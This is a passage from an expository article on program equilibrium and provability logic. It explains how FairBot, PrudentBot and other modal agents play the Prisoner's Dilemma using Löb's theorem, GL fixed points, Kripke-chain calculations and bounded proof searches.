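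If S proves that FairBot₂ cooperates, then FairBot₁'s theory proves it too, and FairBot₁ cooperates. S can prove this implication and the corresponding one with the bots swapped, so the Löbian argument for mutual cooperation holds with □ referring to proofs in S.

The two theories can even contradict each other. One FairBot might use PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both theories contain PA, so PA can serve as S. PA proves that the two FairBots cooperate, and each finds the proof. Other opponents can still exploit the FairBot with the false axiom, but the proof of cooperation here doesn't use that axiom.

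### Whether to cooperate with CooperateBot

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. PA can prove this from CooperateBot's code, so FairBot cooperates with it and earns 2, although defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and defend that judgement with an example they admit is facetious.

Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. If we treat this as the virus's "choice", then with suitable payoffs the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. "Cooperating" with it would mean going out and infecting people in return for its not mutating, and hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that. LaVictoire similarly points out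 that we owe rocks nothing for not falling on us.

One can object that a virus is an easy case because nobody cares what happens to it, whereas a person might have submitted CooperateBot. LaVictoire answers that if you care about the other player, the payoffs should already include that concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs in the table, CooperateBot cooperates whatever you do, so defecting earns you 3 instead of 2.

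A more practical objection is that other opponents may base their moves on how a program treats CooperateBot. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement described a series of such opponents. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the move the opponent makes there. FairBot cooperates with level 0, so level 1 cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot can prove this and cooperates too. The same happens at every higher level, so FairBot always earns 2. A program that defects against CooperateBot earns 3 at level 0, but level 1 copies that defection. If the program is also unexploitable, it defects against level 1 as well, and it earns 1 there and at every higher level.

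Critch and colleagues also see an advantage in FairBot's generosity. A program that cooperates whenever it can verify that its opponent will cooperate gives designers a reason to write cooperative programs that are easy to analyse. They leave open when this would make a whole population more cooperative.

The best policy therefore depends on the likely opponents. Barasz and colleagues expect many things in the world to behave like CooperateBot or DefectBot and act without predicting anyone, and they do not expect programs with contrived preferences to arise naturally. This is a reasonable defence against opponents designed to punish some arbitrary feature of a program, but it is less convincing against the reader's series, since people often judge a stranger by how the stranger treats others.

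### PrudentBot

To defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, a program has to check more than whether its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back, so that check alone can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. LaVictoire's earlier program, Masquerade, defected against CooperateBot but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot.

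PrudentBot also considers how its opponent treats DefectBot. It cooperates with X if and only if X passes two checks:

- **Cooperation check:** PA ⊢ [X(PrudentBot) = C].
- **DefectBot check:** PA+1 ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = D].

The cooperation check makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. PA is sound, so it does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot therefore fails the check, and PrudentBot defects against it. CooperateBot passes the cooperation check but fails the DefectBot check, because it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1, which is also sound, does not prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and earns 3.

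FairBot passes both checks:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot, so PA+1 proves that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.
2. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. So PA+1 ⊢ [FairBot(DefectBot) = D], and FairBot passes the DefectBot check.
3. The proof in line 2 is a finite object, so PA can verify that it exists. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if FairBot passes the cooperation check.
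4. By FairBot's rule, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.
5. Lines 3 and 4 supply both halves of a Löbian circle, so the two programs cooperate.

The match between two PrudentBots works the same way. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that PA does not prove this. So PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot check, and PA can verify that it does. Only the cooperation check remains. If φ is the sentence that PrudentBot cooperates with itself, this check gives ⊢ □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ φ.

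With the payoffs used earlier, and the row player's payoff first, the results are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

### Why the DefectBot check needs PA+1

Suppose the DefectBot check used PA instead. The new program would cooperate with a copy of itself only if PA proved that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so to prove that it does not prove this sentence, PA would have to prove its own consistency. The copy therefore fails the check, and the two programs defect against each other. FairBot fails the check for the same reason.

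The DefectBot check needs a stronger theory than the cooperation check. Using PA+1 for both does not help, because PA+1 would then have to prove its own consistency.

A gap of one step is enough for the matches in the table, but a larger gap lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, while an ordinary FairBot would cooperate with the PA+1 version. If the DefectBot check uses PA+2, PrudentBot cooperates too. Barasz and colleagues note that a stronger theory in this check does not make PrudentBot less safe, because the cooperation check protects it from exploitation.

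### When the theorem helps and when it hinders

LaVictoire's lecture notes, *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, list the Löbian obstacle and cooperation between FairBots as direct uses of Löb's theorem, and FairBot can illustrate both.

Suppose a parent that acts only on proofs in PA wants to send a FairBot to play on its behalf, and needs to prove that no opponent will exploit it. For every X, it must prove that if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's rule, this is the same as

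□[X(FairBot) = C] → [X(FairBot) = C]

This is a reflection principle for statements about opponents. When X is DefectBot, the principle amounts to the consistency of PA, which the parent cannot prove, so the parent cannot approve FairBot for play against all opponents. But if the parent knows that the opponent will be another FairBot, it can prove that both will cooperate, so it can approve FairBot.

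*Intuitive cooperation* illustrates Löb's theorem with a watch seller who promises that if he tells you the watches are genuine, then they are. A seller who will promise this will also tell you that they are genuine. His word gives you little reason to believe him, because it has no effect on the watches. Similarly, a proof that a valve setting is safe doesn't strengthen the pipe, so the parent needs an independent reason to trust the proof. But a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot makes FairBot cooperate. If φ is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", PA can therefore prove □φ → φ from FairBot's code, without assuming that everything PA proves is true.

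PrudentBot still meets the obstacle when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, because no proof will make DefectBot cooperate. It therefore runs this check in PA+1, just as a parent can move to PA+1 to approve a successor that uses PA. In a line of successors, this remedy requires each agent to use a weaker theory than the one before. Two PrudentBots can use the same pair of theories, because neither has to prove that everything the other proves is true. For this check, each only has to prove how the other treats DefectBot, which PA+1 can do from the consistency of PA.

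## The modal logic of provability and its fixed points

The proofs about FairBot and PrudentBot use very little arithmetic. Apart from the programs' code, they need only ordinary propositional logic, the three derivability conditions and Löb's theorem. GL, the Gödel–Löb logic, isolates this part of the reasoning and, for matches like these, replaces the search for a proof in PA with a calculation that fits in a small table.

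### Axioms and rules

The formulas of GL contain letters such as p and q, the constants ⊥ (false) and ⊤ (true), the usual connectives, and □. Every propositional tautology is an axiom, and so are these two formulas for any A and B:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom

The two rules are modus ponens, which derives B from A → B and A, and necessitation, which derives □A from a theorem A. Necessitation corresponds to D1 and the distribution axiom to D2. D3 is not listed because Löb's axiom implies it, which the lecture notes *The Logic of Provability* credit Dick de Jongh with discovering. To derive D3, let B be the formula A ∧ □A.

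1. A → (□B → B). If □B holds then so does □A, since B implies A. Together with A, this gives B.
2. □A → □(□B → B), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □A → □B, by Löb's axiom from line 2.
4. □A → □□A, because B implies □A.

Löb's axiom expresses inside PA what Löb's theorem says about PA from outside, and Löb showed that PA proves it. The theorem is easy to recover from the axiom. If GL proves □A → A, necessitation gives □(□A → A), the axiom gives □A, and modus ponens gives A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modal formula first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

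### Soundness and Solovay's theorem

To turn a modal formula into arithmetic, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as "PA proves". GL is arithmetically sound, meaning that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained from it this way. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that if PA proves every such sentence, GL proves the formula. GL therefore proves every general law of provability that its language can express and PA can prove.

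For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence for which PA does not prove the corresponding disjunction, and PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

Solovay's proof starts from a formula that GL does not prove. Krister Segerberg had already shown that any such formula is false at the root of some finite tree of "worlds". Solovay described a program that starts just before the root and goes through all of PA's proofs in order. It moves to a world further along the tree only when it finds a proof that it will not come to rest there. If PA is sound, the program never moves, since its last move would require a proof of something false. But PA cannot prove that the program never moves, and for each world in the tree, it is consistent with PA that the program comes to rest there. Solovay then replaced each letter in the formula with the sentence "the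 program comes to rest at a world where this letter is true", and PA does not prove the result.

Solovay's theorem holds for PA and for any other theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and never proves that a search succeeds when it does not.

### Fixed points and their uniqueness

A formula is modalized in p if every p in it is inside a box. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every formula φ(p) modalized in p has a fixed point. This is a formula ψ that does not contain p, has no letters that φ(p) lacks, and satisfies

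GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ)

The fixed point is unique in the sense that GL proves any two of them equivalent. Three self-referential sentences from earlier sections have simple fixed points:

| Sentence | Equation | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Henkin's | p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| Gödel's | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| The one in Löb's proof | p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q |

We can check the last row by substituting □q → q for p on the right-hand side, which gives □(□q → q) → q. By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse is easy, so the formula reduces to □q → q. The sentence ψ that Löb's proof builds with the diagonal lemma is therefore equivalent to □φ → φ, which doesn't refer to itself.

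The theorem needs the boxes. Without them, p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every sentence is a solution of p ↔ p.

A statement about what a program does is a sentence of arithmetic and need not have the form of a GL formula. Barasz and colleagues therefore proved a version of uniqueness for arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences each satisfy the same modalized equation, it also proves them equivalent, whichever self-referential trick a programmer used to make the equation hold.

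They took most of their other tools from a 1996 survey by Per Lindström: arithmetic soundness, the existence and uniqueness of fixed points, and a lemma that lets equivalent formulas replace each other even inside boxes. They did not need Solovay's theorem, because they could show that PA proves two programs cooperate by deriving the corresponding formula in GL and applying soundness. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers in agent foundations, uses the theorem for convenience. Someone who has forgotten GL's axioms can show that GL proves a formula by arguing that PA proves every instance of it.

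### A chain of worlds

Using Kripke frames is a quicker way to find fixed points than deriving them from the axioms. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares a possible world to a row in a truth table, except that the value of a boxed formula in one row depends on other rows.

For equations whose only letter is p, and for formulas with no letters, the worlds can form a single chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A is true at world n if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥.

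| World | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | p, if p ↔ □p | p, if p ↔ ¬□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |

□⊥ is false at world 1 and every higher world because ⊥ is false at world 0. The equivalence p ↔ □p also describes FairBot playing against itself. Here □p is true at world 0, so p is true there. That makes □p true at world 1, so p is true there, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world.

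For p ↔ ¬□p, □p is again true at world 0, so p is false there. At every higher world □p is false, because p fails at world 0, and so p is true. The column for p matches the one for ¬□⊥, so ¬□⊥ is the fixed point.

When p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each world depends only on the worlds below, so exactly one column of truth values satisfies the equation. The equation p ↔ ¬p has p outside a box, and neither truth value satisfies it even at world 0.

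The method also handles several equations at once, such as p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p, where □q means that q is provable.

| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

The solutions are □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q.

### Reading the answer off the table

Every column eventually stops changing. Moving up the chain only adds worlds at which A has to be true, so □A can change at most once, from true to false. The boxed formulas determine everything else in a row, and each row determines the next, so if two neighbouring rows match, all later rows are the same. With two different boxed formulas, as in the last example, the values must stop changing by world 2.

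The settled value is the truth value in arithmetic if PA is sound. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, proves that every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, built with the ordinary connectives. If PA is sound, all of these are false, because PA does not prove a contradiction, does not prove that it proves one, and so on. Those that appear in a given combination are also all false in any row far enough up the chain, so the combination has the same value there as in arithmetic. In the example above, p is false and q is true.

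The lower rows show what PA can prove. PA proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula is true at every world. Suppose PA proved such a formula that is false at world 3. World 3 is the only world where □□□□⊥ is true and □□□⊥ is false, so PA would also prove □□□□⊥ → □□□⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □□□⊥, which is false.

The extra axiom of PA+1, ¬□⊥, is false only at world 0, so PA+1 can prove a formula that is false there. More generally, PA+n proves the formulas that are true at every world from n upwards. Gödel's sentence is thus true and provable in PA+1, but not in PA. GL has only one box, but □(¬□⊥ → A) expresses "PA+1 proves A".

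The method gives wrong answers for an unsound theory. One example is PA plus the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction, with □ referring to proofs in this larger theory. The larger theory proves □⊥, so □□⊥ is true, but the column for □□⊥ settles on false.

A chain isn't enough when a formula contains letters that could stand for any sentence. Consider

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p)

This formula is true at every world on a chain, whatever values p and q have. It is false at the world where a tree splits into two branches of one world each, if only p is true on one branch and only q is true on the other, so GL does not prove it. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) explains that if letters may stand only for sentences built from ⊥, □ and the connectives, the result is a stronger logic called GL.3.

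A program can still decide whether GL proves any given formula by checking trees of limited depth, although no program can do the same for PA. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method can take exponential time. *A primer on provability logic* concedes that this "sounds pretty bad" but suggests that the formulas of interest may mostly be short. Barasz and Herreshoff's software was fast enough to check the examples in the cooperation paper.

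### Why provability is not knowledge

The truth axiom, □A → A, is a theorem of S5 and other logics of knowledge but not of GL. At world 0, □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ fails. Adding the axiom would make GL inconsistent, for the same reason that S4 becomes inconsistent if Löb's theorem holds for knowledge.

If PA is sound, however, □A → A is *true* for every sentence A, even where PA cannot prove it. Solovay found a second logic, GLS, for the formulas that are true whatever sentences their letters stand for. Its axioms are the theorems of GL and every instance of □A → A, and it allows modus ponens but not necessitation. We may therefore use the reliability of PA as a premise, but may not conclude that PA proves it. To test whether a formula belongs to GLS, we can check whether GL proves it from the instances □B → B for its finitely many boxed parts □B.

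### What the language leaves out

GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express claims about every opponent, just as it cannot express the tiling parent's claim about every action. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes this loss of expressive power as a trade-off for decidability. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates with Y if it can prove that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with it. "Unexploitable" refers to all possible opponents, so no GL formula describes this program. They list finding a tractable way to study such programs as an open problem.

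Adding quantifiers over numbers to GL removes most of what makes it useful. Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the obvious quantified version lacks the fixed-point property and fails to capture what PA proves about provability. Two years later Valery Vardanyan proved that no other choice of axioms would capture it either, because no program can list all the quantified formulas that PA proves under every reading. Ana Borges and Joost Joosten have since found a decidable fragment with quantifiers, but its only connective is "and", so it cannot express the parent's conditional "if it is provable that this action leads to the goal, then it does".

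GL also cannot express the length of a proof. □A is true whether the shortest proof of A is one line long or too long for any computer to store, but a program that must stop searching can find only the short proof.

□ also cannot simply stand for a high degree of belief. GL proves that □A and □B together imply □(A ∧ B). This would fail if □ meant "at least 99% likely", because two claims that are each 99% likely may be only 98% likely to both be true.

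## Modal agents: which programs the logic can describe and how their matches are computed

Barasz and colleagues defined modal agents, a class of programs whose rules GL can express in full. GL cannot express quantifiers, proof lengths or degrees of belief, but the rules of FairBot and PrudentBot, which are both modal agents, need none of these. A short calculation determines how any two modal agents play against each other.

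### The definition

An agent here is a formula of PA with one free variable, which stands for the code of the opponent. X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a GL formula φ with every letter inside a box, such that for every agent Z

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C])

Each input to φ is a move by the opponent, Z, either against X or against one of a fixed list of third parties, Y₁ to Yₙ.

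Because every letter of φ is inside a box, X responds to what PA can prove about these moves and never directly to the moves. Without this condition, the definition would allow impossible agents. For example, MirrorBot makes the same move as its opponent, and ContraryBot makes the opposite move. When these two meet, no pair of moves fits both rules, and when two MirrorBots meet, two pairs fit. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had earlier studied strategies that depend on the opponent's actual output. Barasz and colleagues point out that in many interesting cases such strategies have several fixed points or none, so the approach does not give an algorithm.

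The third parties must have lower rank than X. A rank-0 agent has no third parties, a rank-1 agent can have only rank-0 agents as third parties, and so on. This restriction ensures that working out one match never requires an endless list of others. Barasz and colleagues compare it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types.

The equivalence must hold for every agent Z, including non-modal agents, and PA must be able to prove it. In the table, p stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot".

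| Agent | Rule | Third party | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | none | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | none | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | none | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

The ¬□⊥ in PrudentBot's rule has the effect of running the DefectBot check in PA+1.

A rule may also mention the moves that third parties make against Z, or X's own move. Barasz and colleagues proved that any such rule reduces to the standard form, because the fixed-point theorem can remove X's own move from it. For example, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, then its opponent cooperates". With no limit on proof length, its move x satisfies x ↔ □(x → p). The fixed point is □p, because substituting □p for x gives □(□p → p), which is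 equivalent to □p by Löb's axiom. CIMCIC is therefore equivalent to FairBot.

*Is there only one FairBot?* notes that Slepnev's version of the program and James Payor's cooperation condition also reduce to FairBot's rule. It asks whether every rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. The FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 is a counterexample. Its rule is □(¬□⊥ → p), so it has rank 0, and it is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But it and PrudentBot defect against each other, whereas PrudentBot and the ordinary FairBot cooperate.

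### Why every match has exactly one outcome

Suppose two rank-0 agents X and Y have the rules φ and χ. If x stands for "X cooperates with Y" and y for "Y cooperates with X", the match is a pair of equations:

x ↔ φ(y)
y ↔ χ(x)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x ↔ φ(χ(x)), where every x is inside a box. By the fixed-point theorem, a formula ψ without sentence letters satisfies this equation. PA proves from the two programs' code that the sentence [X(Y) = C] satisfies it too. By the arithmetical version of the uniqueness of fixed points, PA proves that [X(Y) = C] and ψ are equivalent.

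The equations for agents of higher rank also contain moves in side matches against third parties. An agent of lower rank replaces one of the players in each side match, so we can solve those matches first and substitute the results.

The outcome of a match therefore depends only on the two agents' rules and the rules of any third parties. Every match also has an outcome that some PA+n can prove, because the truth values on the chain of worlds eventually settle. This isn't true of agents in general. An agent could be written to cooperate if and only if PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω has the axioms of every PA+n. No PA+n can prove that this agent cooperates, and if the theories are sound, none can prove that it defects.

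*A primer on provability logic* gives a version of the fixed-point theorem for any number of simultaneous equations. A comment under the post proves it by eliminating one letter at a time, which also gives a procedure for finding the solutions. The theorem implies that the ranks are stricter than necessary, because agents in a finite group could name one another as third parties and each match would still have exactly one outcome, as long as every letter stayed inside a box.

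### The calculation

To find the outcome of a match:

1. Write the equation for each player's move, and the equations for any side matches these mention, until no new matches appear.
2. At world 0, set every boxed formula to true and calculate the moves.
3. At each later world, set □A to true if A is true at every lower world, and calculate the moves again.
4. Stop when every boxed formula, including any inside another box, has the same value in two neighbouring rows. If PA is sound, the players make the moves in the last row.

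When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the only side match that matters is CooperateBot against DefectBot, in which CooperateBot cooperates at every world.

| World | □⊥ | CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot | Cooperation check | DefectBot check | PrudentBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | false |
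| 3 | false | true | true | false | false |

Worlds 0 and 1 differ only in □⊥, but the calculation has to continue because that difference changes a later row. The DefectBot check is □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). The formula inside the outer box is true at world 0, where □⊥ is true, and false at world 1, where □⊥ is false and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The check holds at a world only if this formula is true at every lower world, so it fails from world 2 onwards. PrudentBot therefore defects from world 2 onwards but not at world 1, so PA+2 can prove that it defects, but PA+1 cannot.

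When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the side match is FairBot against DefectBot. FairBot's rule in that match is □⊥, because DefectBot never cooperates.

| World | FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | Cooperation check | DefectBot check | PrudentBot cooperates | FairBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | true |

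FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot excludes that world because □⊥ is true there. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other at every world, so PA proves that they do.

To compute PrudentBot's match against itself, we first need its move against DefectBot. The cooperation check becomes □⊥, and the DefectBot check holds because DefectBot defects against itself, so the move is □⊥. This is the same column as FairBot's, and the rest of the calculation is also the same, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself at every world.

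Now suppose the DefectBot check uses PA, so that the rule is □p ∧ □¬q. This variant's move against DefectBot is still □⊥. Against a copy of itself, the calculation gives:

| World | Copy cooperates with DefectBot | Cooperation check | DefectBot check in PA | Variant cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | false |
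| 3 | false | false | false | false |

The DefectBot check now includes world 0, where the copy cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails at world 1 and the variant defects there. That defection makes the cooperation check fail from world 2 onwards, and the two copies defect against each other. Moving the DefectBot check to PA+1 excludes world 0. Moving it to PA+2 also excludes world 1, which is why PrudentBot can then cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA+1.

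### Behaviour and code

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that the two make the same move. They proved that if Y and Y′ are behaviourally equivalent, then PA proves that any modal agent X makes the same move against both. This follows because PA proves that Y and Y′ make the same moves against X and against each of X's third parties, and provably equivalent sentences can replace each other in X's rule, even inside boxes.

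This rules out CliqueBot as a modal agent. If we add "and 0 = 0" to CliqueBot's formula, the new agent makes the same moves as CliqueBot against every opponent. But its code is different, so CliqueBot defects against it while cooperating with itself. No rule in GL describes CliqueBot, even though it is an ordinary program and much easier to run than FairBot.

A rank-0 agent can consider only how the opponent treats it, so no rank-0 agent both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. To see why, let X be a rank-0 agent with rule φ, and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

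1. FairBot cooperates only on a proof, so PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C].
2. By D1, PA ⊢ □[X(FairBot) = C].
3. By FairBot's rule, PA proves that X's move against FairBot is φ(□[X(FairBot) = C]). By line 2, PA proves the input equivalent to ⊤, so the move is φ(⊤).
4. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X's move against CooperateBot is also φ(⊤).
5. By lines 1 and 3, PA proves φ(⊤), so X cooperates with CooperateBot.

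PrudentBot therefore needs DefectBot, or some other third party, to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. A program that reads its opponent's code can tell them apart without a third party. For example, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose code is exactly FairBot's will defect against CooperateBot. It will also achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot can prove that the program will cooperate with it. The theorem is therefore about agents that respond only to behaviour.

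### Why there is no best modal agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Other programs can earn 3 against this opponent by defecting, while X earns at most 1. Luca Anderlini and David Canning proved related impossibility results for Turing machines in the early 1990s.

This opponent has to recognise X's code, which a modal agent cannot do. Barasz and colleagues therefore asked whether PrudentBot might be the best modal agent, and found three obstacles.

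**TrollBot** cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 1. More generally, if two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Then, for some n, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will therefore cooperate with X, and because PA+n is sound, it will defect against Y. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, the agent can look for a proof that its opponent defects against W instead.

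This obstacle also arises outside the class of modal agents, since any opponent that can predict how a program treats others can reward or punish it for that. Restricting the class to modal agents only prevents opponents from punishing differences in code that do not affect behaviour. A useful standard of optimality would have to specify which opponents matter.

**JustBot** cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because that agent would have to treat FairBot the same way, and FairBot is unexploitable. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, but the program defects because JustBot's code is different, and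 JustBot earns 0.

No comparison among modal agents can reveal JustBot's weakness, because within that class JustBot is exactly as good as FairBot. A designer could therefore test a program against every modal agent and still submit one that an opponent with access to its code would exploit.

**WaitFairBot** is a family of rank-0 agents, one for each number K. If □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row, the rule is

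¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p)

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out the proof because of its length and sketched it in a footnote. For a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot, the argument on the chain of worlds is:

1. □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is true at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone at those worlds, as DefectBot does.
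2. X's move at world K depends only on lower worlds. So at world K, X makes the same move against WaitFairBot as against DefectBot.
3. X's move against DefectBot settles on defection at some world. If K is at or beyond that world, X defects against WaitFairBot at world K.
4. Above world K, WaitFairBot cooperates only if X has cooperated at every lower world from K onwards. X defects at K, so WaitFairBot keeps defecting.
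5. WaitFairBot therefore matches DefectBot at every world in this match, and X defects.

CooperateBot does better here because WaitFairBot cooperates with it for every K. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) also does better, though a WaitFairBot with a larger K will defeat that FairBot too. Barasz and colleagues conclude that a modal agent has only finite predictive power.

Part of this limit comes from GL. Consider a FairBot that uses PA+ω, and so accepts a proof from any PA+n. It defects against DefectBot and still cooperates with WaitFairBot for every K:

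1. PA+ω proves ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥, which is the first half of WaitFairBot's rule.
2. If PA+ω proves that WaitFairBot cooperates, this FairBot cooperates, and PA can verify that it does. This satisfies the second half.
3. PA+ω can prove lines 1 and 2, so it proves that if WaitFairBot provably cooperates, then it cooperates.
4. By Löb's theorem for PA+ω, WaitFairBot does cooperate, and so does the FairBot.

By the previous result, this FairBot cannot be a modal agent. It still fails against an opponent that also requires PA+ω to be consistent. Any program that reasons in a single theory will fail against some opponent of this kind, but failing once a finite K is large enough is a feature of modal agents.

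Barasz and colleagues did not rule out a useful standard of optimality, and they thought allowing quantifiers over agents might remove some obstacles. The lack of a best agent doesn't prevent good outcomes in particular matches. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* observes that FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of players can all gain by changing programs together. Neither player can earn more than 2 by switching alone, because both programs are unexploitable, and no outcome gives both players more than 2.

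This is easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in many other games, because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not solve it. Games with three players are harder still. If a majority must agree on how to divide a prize or everyone loses it, access to one another's code does not determine which majority should form.

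### Checking the results by computer

Barasz and Herreshoff's software can confirm the results of particular matches, but running matches cannot prove the theorem that modal agents respond only to behaviour, because the theorem covers infinitely many agents.

A proof assistant can check theorems of that kind, because it verifies each step of a general argument. A. M. Berns's Lean 4 library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) includes ModalAgents, a formalisation of the 2014 paper's modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues describe ModalAgents as the closest earlier work to their own formalisation of programs with limited proof searches. ModalAgents puts no bound on provability, so it has no proof lengths, and it has no evaluator for running the programs. Duclaux and colleagues' language has proof lengths and an evaluator. It also has a test for whether the opponent is literally a given program,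 which no modal agent can perform.

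## What changes when proofs must be short

Modal agents accept proofs of any length, but no real program can search through proofs of every length. Barasz and colleagues defended this "bait-and-switch" by writing that a reader could construct a terminating version of every agent in their 2014 paper, and that "with the right parameters" all the theorems would hold for these versions. In 2022, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic were enough to do this for every modal agent.

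The claim is correct for two FairBots, although proving it takes much more work than the calculation in GL. PrudentBot is harder because one of its checks needs a proof that another program's search will fail.

### Programs with a proof budget

A program's budget k is the maximum length, in characters, of the proofs it considers. Critch and colleagues show the effect of k with CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a budget of 10 characters, no proof about DefectBot is short enough, so CUPOD cooperates and earns 0. With a budget of a billion, CUPOD finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

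Duclaux and colleagues call this program CupodBot(k). Their name for DUPOC, the FairBot with a limit on proof length, is DupocBot(k). DupocBot(k) looks through every string of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so it always halts.

□ₖφ means that φ has a proof of length at most k. If φ is the statement that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate, their code guarantees □ₖφ → φ. Löb's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires □φ → φ, where the proof of φ may have any length. If the shortest proof of φ were longer than k, neither program would find it and both would defect.

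### Critch's bounded theorem

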